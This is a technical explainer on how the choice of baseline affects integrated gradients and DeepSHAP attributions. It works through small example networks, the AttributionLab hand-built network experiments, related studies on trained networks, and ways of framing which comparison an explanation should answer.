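# Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients and DeepSHAP when the true baseline is unknown

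## What a baseline is and how the two methods use it

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a blood-test result) a number, called its attribution, for its share of that output. If a neural network labels a photograph "goldfinch", every pixel gets an attribution, and a large positive one means that the pixel raised the goldfinch score. Developers use attributions to find faults in a model, and medical specialists may use them to decide how far to trust a prediction.

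Integrated gradients (IG) and DeepSHAP explain a neural network's output for one input by comparing it with the output for a second input, called the baseline. The user supplies the baseline, which represents the absence of features. Each method then divides the difference between the two outputs among the features. DeepSHAP and some versions of IG can also use several baselines, known as a background set, which is usually a sample of real data.

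A feature's contribution depends on what the input is compared with. Suppose a pricing formula adds $2,000 for every square metre of floor space, and a flat has 100 square metres. Its floor space contributes $200,000 compared with a flat with no floor space, $20,000 compared with an average flat of 90 square metres, and minus $40,000 compared with a neighbour's flat of 120. The formula and the flat are the same in each case, so we can't say how much the floor space mattered without specifying the other flat. Similarly, a claim that a pixel mattered is incomplete without a comparison image.

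*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, bases the need for a baseline on how people assign blame. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, lists "Compared to what?" among five questions that attribution methods answer, explicitly or implicitly, and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The choice of baseline can change the ranking of features as well as the size of their attributions. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that, with IG and related methods, a feature with a large attribution under one baseline can be irrelevant under another.

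### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a network's output with respect to a feature measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Some of the earliest attribution maps simply used gradients to measure importance, but gradients can understate a feature's importance when the output saturates. The output often rises steeply as evidence accumulates and then flattens, so the gradient is close to zero at the actual input, where evidence is plentiful.

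Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give x no credit for the rise, even though x alone produced it.

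IG avoids the problem by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline and f for the model's output. The attribution of feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\times\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input. For an image and a black baseline, the picture fades in from black. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along this path, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from baseline to input. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The feature changes by 2, so x receives an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the function's output.

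The baseline enters this formula twice. In the first factor, it is subtracted from the input, so a feature whose value equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, however strongly the model relies on it. In the integral, it sets where the path starts, and so determines the intermediate inputs at which the method evaluates the gradients. In a neural network, changing one feature's baseline value can therefore change the attributions of all the other features. In the pricing formula, by contrast, a new baseline value for floor space would leave the attribution of the number of bathrooms unchanged.

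Computers replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\times\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which was highly nonlinear.

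A property called completeness tells the user whether m is large enough. It states that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, the rate at which the output changes with α is the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the distance (x_i − x′_i). Adding up those rates from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output. If the computed attributions miss this total by a wide margin, the calculation needs more steps. This argument assumes nothing about x′ except that the path starts there, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article on choosing baselines for image models, states that completeness holds for any baseline. A correct total is therefore a check on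 the arithmetic, not on the choice of baseline.

The theoretical case for IG also leaves the choice of baseline to the user. Path methods accumulate gradients along some route from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that only these methods always satisfy completeness and three other conditions, including implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. They then prove that among single-path methods, only the straight line treats interchangeable features alike. Both results take the baseline as given.

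### Shapley values with a baseline

DeepSHAP has a different ancestry. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost or gain among players. Let the players join one at a time in a random order, and note how much the total changes as each one arrives. A player's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order. With N for the set of n players and v(S) for the total that a group S achieves alone,

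$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

For a model, the features are the players and the output is the total. A game can go ahead without one of its players, but most networks need a value for every input, so someone has to decide what v(S) means when some features are absent.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that researchers had made this decision in several ways, with very different results. The version that they recommend, Baseline Shapley, sets each absent feature to its baseline value:

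$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})$$

Baseline Shapley runs the model with the features in a set S at their actual values and all others at their values in the baseline x′. A feature's attribution is its average effect on the output as it switches from its baseline value to its actual value, over all orders of switching the features. Random Baseline Shapley draws the baseline from a distribution and averages the attributions. Another definition averages the model's output over data that match the input on the features in S. In a diabetes model that used only three of its ten features, Sundararajan and Najmi found that this definition gave the unused features non-zero attributions, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

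Baseline Shapley also satisfies completeness, but it can disagree with IG even when both use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1. IG attributes the whole change to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path from baseline to input. Baseline Shapley switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages over the possible orders. The output changes only when the second feature is switched, and each feature is second in half the orders, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

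Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for large inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000 factorial possible orders. Even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Most of those runs use images that mix pixels from the input and the baseline, and these may not resemble anything in the training data.

### DeepSHAP, step by step

DeepSHAP avoids the orderings by working through the network's layers. It builds on DeepLIFT. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced that method, which uses finite differences rather than gradients.

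1. Run the network once on the input and once on a baseline, and record the value of every unit both times. Each unit now has a difference between the two runs.
2. At each nonlinear unit, such as a ReLU, divide the difference in the unit's output by the difference in its input. DeepLIFT calls this ratio a multiplier, and this way of setting it the Rescale rule. If the input difference is close to zero, the division becomes unstable and the ordinary gradient takes its place.
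3. At each linear connection, use the weight as the multiplier.
4. Work backwards from the output to the features. Multiply the multipliers along each route through the network and add up the routes that lead to the same feature.
5. Multiply each feature's total by (x_i − x′_i), the difference between its actual value and its baseline value.
6. Repeat for every baseline in the background set and average the results.

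Step 4 has the form of the chain rule from calculus, with ratios over finite jumps in place of derivatives. For a feature x_i, a layer of units y_j and an output z,

$$m_{x_i z} = \sum_j m_{x_i y_j}\, m_{y_j z}$$

The ratio handles saturation, as IG does. In the one-variable function above, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at x = 2, and its output goes from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5 even though the gradient at x = 2 is zero. The function's two minus signs cancel during backpropagation, so x receives 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it does under IG. Completeness also holds. For a single baseline, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), and for a background set, they sum to f(x) minus the average output over the set.

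The averaging in step 6 was a later addition to DeepSHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, first described the method with one baseline, the average of the inputs. This treats the output at the average input as if it were the average of the outputs, which is reliable only for a linear model. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, called this a problem in the original formulation and replaced it. Their proof starts from a Shapley value in which absent features take their values from members of the background set, and the output is averaged over those members. The Shapley value also averages over feature orderings, and since both averages are finite sums, either can be taken first. One can therefore compute all the attributions for each baseline separately and average them at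 the end. Expected gradients, the version of IG that averages over a background set, uses the same procedure.

The values averaged in step 6 are approximations, however, although in a fully linear network they are exact Shapley values. A ReLU alone also causes no error, because it has one input, which accounts for the entire change in its output. The error arises when that input combines several features. The Rescale rule then divides the change among the features in proportion to their weighted differences, as though the unit were linear between its two recorded values. An exact calculation would switch the features one at a time, and the first might get no credit because it fails to push the unit past its threshold. Chen and colleagues accept the approximation because it takes about as long as one backward pass and preserves completeness.

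How closely DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley values depends on the network. Chen and colleagues tested the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100) with an all-zero baseline and 100 random inputs with values between −1,000 and 1,000. The Rescale rule's attributions were much further from the exact Shapley values than those of a modified rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that when the min function above is built from a ReLU in the usual way, Rescale attributes everything to the smaller input. In that case, DeepSHAP matches IG instead of the Shapley value it is supposed to approximate.

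DeepSHAP can also give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) agree at every input. At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The DeepLIFT calculation gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second, because x₁ passes through two ReLUs in the second network and DeepLIFT computes a separate ratio for each. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) acknowledge this limitation in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They suggest using DeepSHAP for debugging and for finding leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest methods with firmer guarantees or inherently interpretable models.

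### One small network and two baselines

We can see what the baseline does in a network with a single unit, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For the input (2, 1), the output is 2. All figures here are calculated for illustration.

With the baseline (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU is −1 at the baseline and 2 at the input. Along IG's straight path the sum equals 3α − 1, which is positive only after α = 1/3. The gradient is therefore 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so it averages 2/3 for both features. Multiplying this average by each feature's distance from the baseline, 2 and 1, gives attributions of 1.33 and 0.67. DeepSHAP gets the same attributions by dividing the change in the ReLU's output, 2, by the change in its input, 3, which gives a multiplier of 2/3. The two methods agree here because there is a single unit whose input changes at a constant rate along the path, so the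 average gradient equals this ratio. In deeper networks their attributions can differ.

This example also shows the effect of the step count. With m = 1, the sum uses only the gradient at the input and gives (2, 1), which totals 3, although completeness requires 2. The total is 2.1 with ten steps and 2.01 with a hundred.

If the baseline moves to (0, 1), the second feature has the same value at the baseline and at the input, so its distance is zero and it gets no attribution. The sum inside the ReLU starts at 0 and is positive from the first step, so the multiplier is 1. The first feature's attribution rises from 1.33 to 2, even though only the second feature's baseline value has changed.

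| Baseline | Output at baseline | IG | DeepSHAP | Exact Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1.33, 0.67) | (1.33, 0.67) | (1.50, 0.50) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Both, averaged | 0 | (1.67, 0.33) | (1.67, 0.33) | (1.75, 0.25) |

The last column shows DeepSHAP's approximation error. From (0, 0), switching x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and x₂ then adds another 1. Switching x₂ first changes nothing, and x₁ then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The original DeepSHAP recipe would use the single average baseline (0, 0.5) and give attributions of (1.6, 0.4), which also differ from the averaged attributions of (1.67, 0.33).

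These gaps between methods are smaller than the gap between baselines. Depending on the baseline, the second feature is credited with a third of the output or none of it. We can't use completeness to choose between the two baselines, because every row of the table sums to 2, or the output at the baseline, because it is 0 in both cases. Other baselines are possible too. The network outputs 0 wherever x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, so (2, −1) also qualifies if negative values are allowed. With that baseline, both methods give (0, 2), which assigns all the credit to the second feature.

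Choosing the right baseline requires knowing what the feature values mean, because the formula for f is the same whichever baseline is right. If x₂ comes from a sensor that reads 1 when nothing is in front of it, then (0, 1) represents absence and the second feature contributed nothing. If the sensor's resting value is 0, the right baseline is (0, 0).

### True and neutral baselines

In this example, the true baseline differs from a neutral baseline, though discussions of baselines often conflate the two. The true baseline is the input that the model treats as containing none of the features it uses. A neutral baseline is any input for which the model's output favours no answer, such as a score near zero or a probability at the decision threshold, whatever features the input contains. Many inputs can be neutral. If a score of zero favours no answer, then (0, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) all are.

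When a baseline is neutral, meaning that the model's output there is close to zero, the attributions add up to roughly the output being explained, so a reader can take them as shares of the prediction without thinking about the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check for a near-zero score, but they explain that this check is not enough. Tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant" but still shows a microscope. If that image were the baseline, features of the microscope would appear in the attributions, so Sundararajan and colleagues also ask that the baseline convey "a complete absence of signal".

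A true baseline can also be far from neutral. Imagine a classifier for a disease that affects one patient in a hundred. Given a record with no informative features, a well-calibrated model should return a probability of about 1%, far below the 50% decision threshold. A neutral record, one that scores 50%, must already contain substantial evidence for the disease. Attributions computed against the neutral record explain why a patient falls on one side of the threshold, while those computed against the empty record explain why the model scores the patient differently from someone it has no information about.

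A neutral baseline is easy to recognise, since one run of the model gives its score. The true baseline of a trained network is harder to identify, because training sets the weights without specifying which input counts as empty. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that they knew its true baseline, a uniform image in a very dark grey. IG failed in their test when it started from plain black instead.

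## How a nearly black baseline failed where the true one was known

Zhang and colleagues presented AttributionLab at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2023. They built it to test whether attribution methods are faithful, meaning that the features a method highlights are the ones the network uses. Such a test needs a network whose workings are known beforehand, and they argue that training can't reliably produce one.

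### Why Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand

In earlier tests, researchers designed synthetic images in which certain features determined the label, trained a network on them, and marked an attribution method down if it highlighted anything else. These tests assume that a network with perfect accuracy has learned to use the intended features, but many networks can fit the same data equally well while using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. For example, a network that separates squares from circles may use the whole outline or only the corners. If it uses only the corners, a tester who expects the map to highlight the whole square will mark a correct map as wrong.

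Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a dataset of two images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The other showed a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. A network trained on the pair reached 100% accuracy. It still classified both images correctly when they contained only the shapes near the edge, but did no better than guessing when they contained only the central shapes. Two images are an extreme case, but they show that perfect accuracy doesn't reveal which features a network uses.

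Zhang and colleagues therefore designed the network as well as the data and chose every weight themselves. These choices determine both the correct attributions and the true baseline.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

The main task is to name the most common colour among an image's pixels. The background of every image is a uniform grey that looks almost black. Its RGB value is (20, 20, 20), which gives the intensities of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. Four patches lie on the background, each a triangle, square or circle of random size with its own colour. Each pixel in a patch is equally likely to take the patch's colour or keep the background colour.

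The first part of the network detects colours, pixel by pixel. The second part counts the pixels of each patch colour. The third part passes the counts on unchanged. Zhang and colleagues included it only because image classifiers usually end in layers of this kind. The softmax function then converts the four counts into probabilities that sum to 1.

Because of the softmax, an extra red pixel raises the probability of red and lowers the probabilities of the other three colours. Each pixel of a given colour has the same effect on that colour's count. The correct attributions are therefore +1 for every pixel of the winning colour, −1 for every pixel of the other three colours and 0 for the background. The true baseline in this task, an image that is all background, is also neutral because it gives four counts of zero and a probability of 25% for each colour.

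The colour detectors use only ReLUs. The basic unit checks whether a whole number x is greater than i:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

It returns 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one such unit from another gives a unit that returns 1 only when x equals N:

$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\bigr)$$

A detector for the colour (R, G, B) combines three of these, one for each intensity:

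$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\bigr)$$

The sum inside the brackets is positive only if all three intensities match, so the detector returns 1 for its own colour and 0 for any other colour.

A network built from these parts alone would ignore all colours except the four it counts. Black would then be as good a baseline as dark grey, because neither would change any count. But a trained network can produce unpredictable output for input values absent from training, because training constrains its output only on inputs like those in the training data. Zhang and colleagues call this the unseen-data effect.

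To imitate it, they added extra channels to the colour detector, each computing

$$R(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(1-\sum_i C_i(r,g,b)\Bigr)$$

The sum covers the detectors for the four patch colours and the background. R is 0 for those five colours and 1 for any other. Random weights connect the extra channels to the counting layers, so an unfamiliar colour disturbs the counts in ways unrelated to the task. The dataset contains no unfamiliar colours, and the network classifies every image in it correctly.

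The extra channels respond fully to any unfamiliar colour, even one very close to a familiar colour. A pixel of (19, 20, 20), which the eye can't distinguish from the background, activates them as strongly as pure black does.

### Scoring an attribution map

Zhang and colleagues compared each attribution map with the correct one using precision, recall and F1, three standard measures for classifiers. Ordinary precision is the fraction of selected items that are relevant, and ordinary recall is the fraction of relevant items that were selected. Attribution maps don't select pixels outright, since each pixel gets a continuous value, so they used soft versions. With a_j for the attribution of feature j and g_j for its correct value,

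$$\mathrm{Precision}=\frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|},\qquad \mathrm{Recall}=\frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

Soft precision is the share of all attribution, in absolute size, that lies on relevant pixels. Soft recall is the average size of the attributions on the relevant pixels. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\mathrm{Precision}\times\mathrm{Recall}}{\mathrm{Precision}+\mathrm{Recall}}$$

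Recall makes sense only if the attributions are on the same scale as the correct values. With the true baseline, the attributions for a clear winner sum to only about 0.75, because its probability rises from 25% to nearly 100%, and that total is spread over all the coloured pixels. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescaled each map before scoring it, dividing positive attributions by the largest positive one and negative attributions by the absolute value of the most negative one.

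The formulas for the overall score use absolute values, so a relevant pixel counts as a success even if its attribution has the wrong sign. To test signs, Zhang and colleagues also scored the positive and negative parts of each map separately, against the pixels that should be positive and negative respectively. They set the pass mark at an F1 of 0.5, which is lenient because a method with perfect recall passes even if only a third of its attribution lies on relevant pixels.

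### Black against very dark grey

IG failed the test when it started from (0, 0, 0) and passed when it started from (20, 20, 20). Both runs used the same network, images and method. Most of the improvement was in precision.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Occlusion, a simpler method that covers one small window of the image at a time with the baseline colour and records how much the output changes. They used a window five pixels square and moved it three pixels at a time. Occlusion too failed with black and passed with the true background colour.

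The researchers plotted the scores but gave only the rankings as numbers. When they counted only pixels of the winning colour as relevant, Occlusion came sixth and IG seventh of eight methods. Their papers are inconsistent about the baseline settings. The main text gives black as IG's default baseline, while one version of the appendix lists the true baseline for both IG and Occlusion. That is probably a slip, because the researchers name a black baseline as the problem when they discuss the results in the same appendix, and another version lists black for both methods. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main comparison, which labels the two baselines.

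The two factors in the IG formula explain the failure. With the true baseline, a background pixel doesn't change between baseline and input, so its attribution is exactly zero. With a black baseline, each of the pixel's three intensities differs by 20, so the gradients along the path affect its attribution. At the start of the path, the pixel has a colour the network doesn't recognise, so the extra channels are on. They are off by the end, and IG attributes the resulting change in output to the pixel. Because the weights that determine this change are random, background pixels receive random positive and negative attributions.

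According to the detector formulas, as a background pixel brightens from 0 to 20, the background detector stays at 0 until the pixel's intensities reach 19⅔, then rises to 1 at 20. The extra channels stay fully on for the first 98.3% of the path and switch off over the last 1.7%. All of the background pixel's attribution comes from this final stretch. An IG calculation with 50 evenly spaced steps would evaluate only one point in it, the endpoint, so the attributions could contain numerical error as well as error from the baseline.

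Even with the true baseline, IG takes a patch pixel through many colours that never occur in the dataset on the way from dark grey to orange, and the extra channels come on and go off again. If the later layers only add up what they receive, these two changes cancel, since the extra channels are off at both ends. From black, the channels start on and end off, so a net change remains. In a trained network, whose later layers are nonlinear, the changes may not cancel exactly even with the true baseline.

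Occlusion fails for the same reason, even though it uses no path. Covering part of the background with black introduces an unfamiliar colour and changes the output, so the method assigns importance to pixels that the network does not use. If the covering patch matches the background, the image and the output stay the same.

One way to check this explanation would be to remove the extra channels and repeat the test with a black baseline, which should then do no harm. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods in a setting they describe as free of the unseen-data effect, and Occlusion came second and IG fourth of eight. This result fits the explanation, but the ranking counted pixels of all four patch colours as relevant, while the earlier one counted only the winning colour. According to the appendix, the colour detector in this setting also still has its extra channels, which contradicts the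 setting's title. The rankings therefore add little to the argument from the formulas.

### How small errors add up over an image

Most of an image is often background, so an error that is tiny at each pixel can add up to more than the real signal. The figures below are calculated for illustration, using a simplified network that adds up one contribution from each pixel of a 224 by 224 image. An object covers 2,500 pixels, each adding 1 to the score, and the other 47,676 are background and add nothing, so the image scores 2,500. With the true baseline, IG gives every object pixel 1 and every background pixel 0, so precision is 1.

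Now suppose that the network was never trained on black, and that every black pixel contributes 0.05. The object's pixels already contribute 0.05 each in the black baseline, so their attributions fall to 0.95. Each background pixel goes from contributing 0.05 in the baseline to contributing nothing in the image, so its attribution is −0.05. There are about 19 times as many background pixels as object pixels, so the attributions total 2,375 on the object and −2,384 on the background, and precision drops to about 0.50.

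In this case the baseline's own score would reveal the problem, because an all-black image scores 2,509, more than the image with the object in it. The score would not reveal it if black instead added 0.05 at half the positions and subtracted 0.05 at the other half, with both halves spread evenly over object and background. The errors would then cancel, and the all-black image would score 0, as the true baseline does. Each background pixel would still get an attribution of 0.05 or −0.05, and precision would be about 0.51.

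| Baseline | Effect of a black pixel | Score of the baseline | Attribution on object, absolute | Attribution on background, absolute | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True background | not used | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Black | adds 0.05 | 2,509 | 2,375 | 2,384 | 0.50 |
| Black | adds 0.05 at half the positions, subtracts 0.05 at the rest | 0 | 2,500 | 2,384 | 0.51 |

A neutral score therefore doesn't prove that a baseline is right. The score here is the sum of more than 50,000 errors, so it can be zero even if every individual error is nonzero.

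These figures use attributions before any rescaling. AttributionLab rescales positive and negative values separately. In this example no pixel truly counts against the object, so the most negative attribution is −0.05, and rescaling would turn it into −1. Precision would then be about 0.05 in the second row and 0.09 in the third, and the black baseline would fail. Dividing all the attributions by the same number would instead give an F1 of about 0.67 in both rows, which is a pass. The choice of rescaling matters less in the real colour task, because pixels of the three losing colours have genuine negative attributions. Still, whether a baseline passes depends partly on how the scores are calculated, and the background attributions themselves are firmer evidence.

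### DeepSHAP's sign errors

DeepSHAP passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of its attributions, but failed when they scored the positive and negative parts separately. It placed most of its attribution on the coloured patches, as it should, but often gave negative values to pixels of the winning colour and positive values to the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP can identify relevant features but is "not effective in determining the direction of the contribution". They saw a similar mixture of signs on neighbouring, similarly coloured pixels when they applied DeepSHAP to VGG16, a network trained on photographs, although nobody knows the correct signs there.

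In the colour task, Zhang and colleagues tried both the all-zero baseline and (20, 20, 20) with IG and Occlusion, but the appendix lists only the all-zero baseline for DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP's sign errors could therefore come from the method, the baseline or both.

A wrong baseline can reverse a sign by itself. In the illustration above, if black adds 1.5 at some position instead of 0.05, an object pixel there gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. But a background pixel there would get −1.5, and large attributions on the background would have lowered DeepSHAP's overall precision, which was high. IG, which also used black, did put substantial attribution on the background. This difference suggests that DeepSHAP's rules for passing differences back through the network contributed to the result. Running DeepSHAP from the true baseline on the same images would show how much they contributed.

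In AttributionLab's second task, the true baseline is black. Each image has white pixels scattered within four irregular patches on a black background. The network counts the white pixels and returns the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, 30 by default, so an image with 100 white pixels gives 10. All white pixels are equally relevant, and black pixels are irrelevant. IG and DeepSHAP achieved optimal precision and recall on nearly all the images with an all-zero baseline.

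This shows that both methods can do well from the right baseline, but it doesn't rule out DeepSHAP as the cause of the sign errors. All the relevant pixels in this task have the same correct value, so there are no opposing colours for a method to confuse. The network also has a single output, with no softmax to make classes compete, and the images are greyscale. Both the baseline and the task changed, so we can't conclude that the baseline alone produced the better result.

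The second task also shows that the scores depend little on the size of the attributions. If an output of 10 is divided equally among 100 pixels, each gets 0.1. Rescaling turns every 0.1 into 1, and the map scores perfectly. The same map would score perfectly if the output were 20.

### From a hand-built network to trained ones

Zhang and colleagues built the misbehaviour into their network, so the colour task shows how a nearly invisible error in the baseline can ruin IG's attributions, but not how often it does. They acknowledge that their model doesn't fully resemble a trained network, and their hand-built networks handle only images and use older architectures, not transformers. On VGG16, changing the baseline made IG and Occlusion highlight different objects in the same photograph. This confirms that the choice matters in a trained network, but without a known true baseline they couldn't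 tell which map was right.

The mechanism doesn't depend on hand-set weights. Sarpong and Commey describe it in general terms: the early part of the path from an all-zero baseline can lie outside the region the training data covers, where training hasn't constrained the gradients. Experiments are needed to measure how badly a trained network behaves there.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, tested baselines for IG on a trained network where the true baseline was known from the data. They inserted a tumour-shaped object into a random half of a set of tumour-free brain scans and trained a classifier to tell the altered scans from the unaltered ones. The true baseline for each altered scan is its original, which is the same image without the object. They then moved the baseline step by step from the original scan,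 through approximations produced by generative models, to an all-zero image, and measured at each step how well IG's attributions matched the inserted object.

The match worsened gradually as the baseline moved away from the original scan. There was no sudden collapse of the kind that AttributionLab's switch would produce. Geiger and colleagues also proved a limit on the error. Write b for the baseline in use, x* for the true one and x for the input. Then

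$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x;b)-\mathrm{IG}(x;x^*)\rVert_2 \;\le\; \Bigl(\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert x-x^*\rVert_2+G_\infty\Bigr)\,\lVert b-x^*\rVert_2$$

The double bars with subscript 2 mean straight-line distance over all the pixels. L limits how quickly the gradient can change between points, and G∞ is the largest gradient for any single feature along the paths. The error is at most a constant times the distance between the two baselines, so if the constant is small, a slightly wrong baseline causes only a small error.

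This seems to contradict AttributionLab, where an almost invisible change of baseline was enough to make IG fail. Part of the explanation is that black is far from the dark grey background when distance is measured over a whole image. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 20 gives a distance of about 7,760. An image with 2,500 orange pixels of (255, 127, 0) on the dark grey background is about 12,950 from the true baseline, so black is about 60% as far from the true baseline as the image being explained is.

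The bound also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly. AttributionLab's detectors switch from 0 to 1 within a single intensity level out of 255, and the gradient of a ReLU jumps at its threshold. The bound therefore doesn't strictly apply to AttributionLab's network or to other ReLU networks, although a trained network may be smooth enough for the bound to be a useful guide. Even where the bound applies, it limits only the worst-case error, so a nearer baseline can still give a larger error than a more distant one.

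The experiment by Geiger and colleagues also has a weakness. When the baseline is the original scan, every pixel outside the inserted object has the same value in the baseline and the input, so IG gives it zero attribution whatever the classifier has learned. This guarantees a good score for that baseline, so the useful evidence is the gradual decline in score as the baseline moves from the original scan to the all-zero image. IG with the true baseline also guarantees zero attribution for the background in AttributionLab, but there the hand-set weights confirm that zero is correct. In the brain scans, the classifier might rely on only part of the object, such as its edge.

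A baseline can also mislead when the path from it stays within familiar data. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) compares pairs of baselines on small synthetic datasets with known class boundaries. With the baseline the paper recommends, IG gave only positive attributions, and the gradients at the baseline had the same signs as those accumulated along the path. With a faulty baseline, different segments of the decision boundary influenced the gradients and corrupted the attributions. These examples rely on the paper's own definition of the best baseline.

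Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, also set network weights by hand, for the same reason as Zhang and colleagues, and added comparable trained networks. Their benchmark isolates one kind of behaviour at a time. In one pair of dataset and network, the output depends on a feature being zero, as a heart-risk model's output should when a patient's heart rate is zero. An all-zero baseline then gives no credit to the value that determines the prediction, because the input and the baseline are both zero and there is no difference to attribute. This is the opposite of the error with AttributionLab's black baseline, which gave credit to pixels that the network did not use.

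## Deciding what the input should be compared with

An all-zero baseline produced misleading IG attributions in AttributionLab's colour task, because black never appeared in the data, and in the heart-rate example, because a heart rate of zero is highly meaningful. Such mistakes are easier to see when the intended comparison is in words, so the first step is to write it as a question before choosing any numbers: "Why did the model give this output rather than the output for ...?" The blank can be an input with no signal, an input with a neutral prediction, a typical case or a specific alternative.

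### Four comparisons for one prediction

Suppose a lender's model gives a loan applicant a 30% risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. The figures in this table are invented.

| Compared with | Baseline | Output at baseline | Total to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of signal | An application that contains no information | 15% | 15 points |
| Neutral prediction | An application exactly at the cutoff | 20% | 10 points |
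| Typical case | A sample of past applicants | 8% on average | 22 points |
| Specific alternative | One applicant whom the lender accepted | 12% | 18 points |

By completeness, the attributions in each row add up to the last column. An applicant who wants to know why the lender refused needs the comparison with the cutoff, while a risk analyst who wants to know what makes this applicant unusual needs the one with past applicants. Mixing them up can mislead. If the applicant's income is below average but equal to the income on the borderline application, it counts against the applicant in the analyst's explanation but gets zero attribution in the applicant's.

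The absence comparison is probably closest to what people mean when they ask how much a feature contributed, but it is the hardest to carry out. The 15% in the table is the model's output for a blank form. If the training data contained no blank forms, that number may be meaningless.

A neutral baseline is defined by its output, and many different applications could score exactly 20%. A typical baseline is defined by its input values, from which the model computes the output.

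With a classifier, the specific alternative is often another class, as in "why a fox and not a dog?" One way to answer is to keep the baseline and explain the fox score minus the dog score. IG and Shapley values are both linear in the output, so the result is the fox attributions minus the dog attributions, as long as both use the same baseline. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, warns that using a separate background set for each class makes attributions inconsistent across classes. Another way is to use a picture of a dog as the baseline, either a real one or one that a generative model has made from the fox picture.

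### Is there a true baseline to find?

Researchers disagree about whether there is a correct baseline. AttributionLab has one, because Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights so that the correct baseline is known, and a user who thinks that black represents absence is wrong about that network. This claim is hard to extend to trained networks. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may have no true baseline, or it may have more than one, for example if it treats fog and a blank wall as equally empty.

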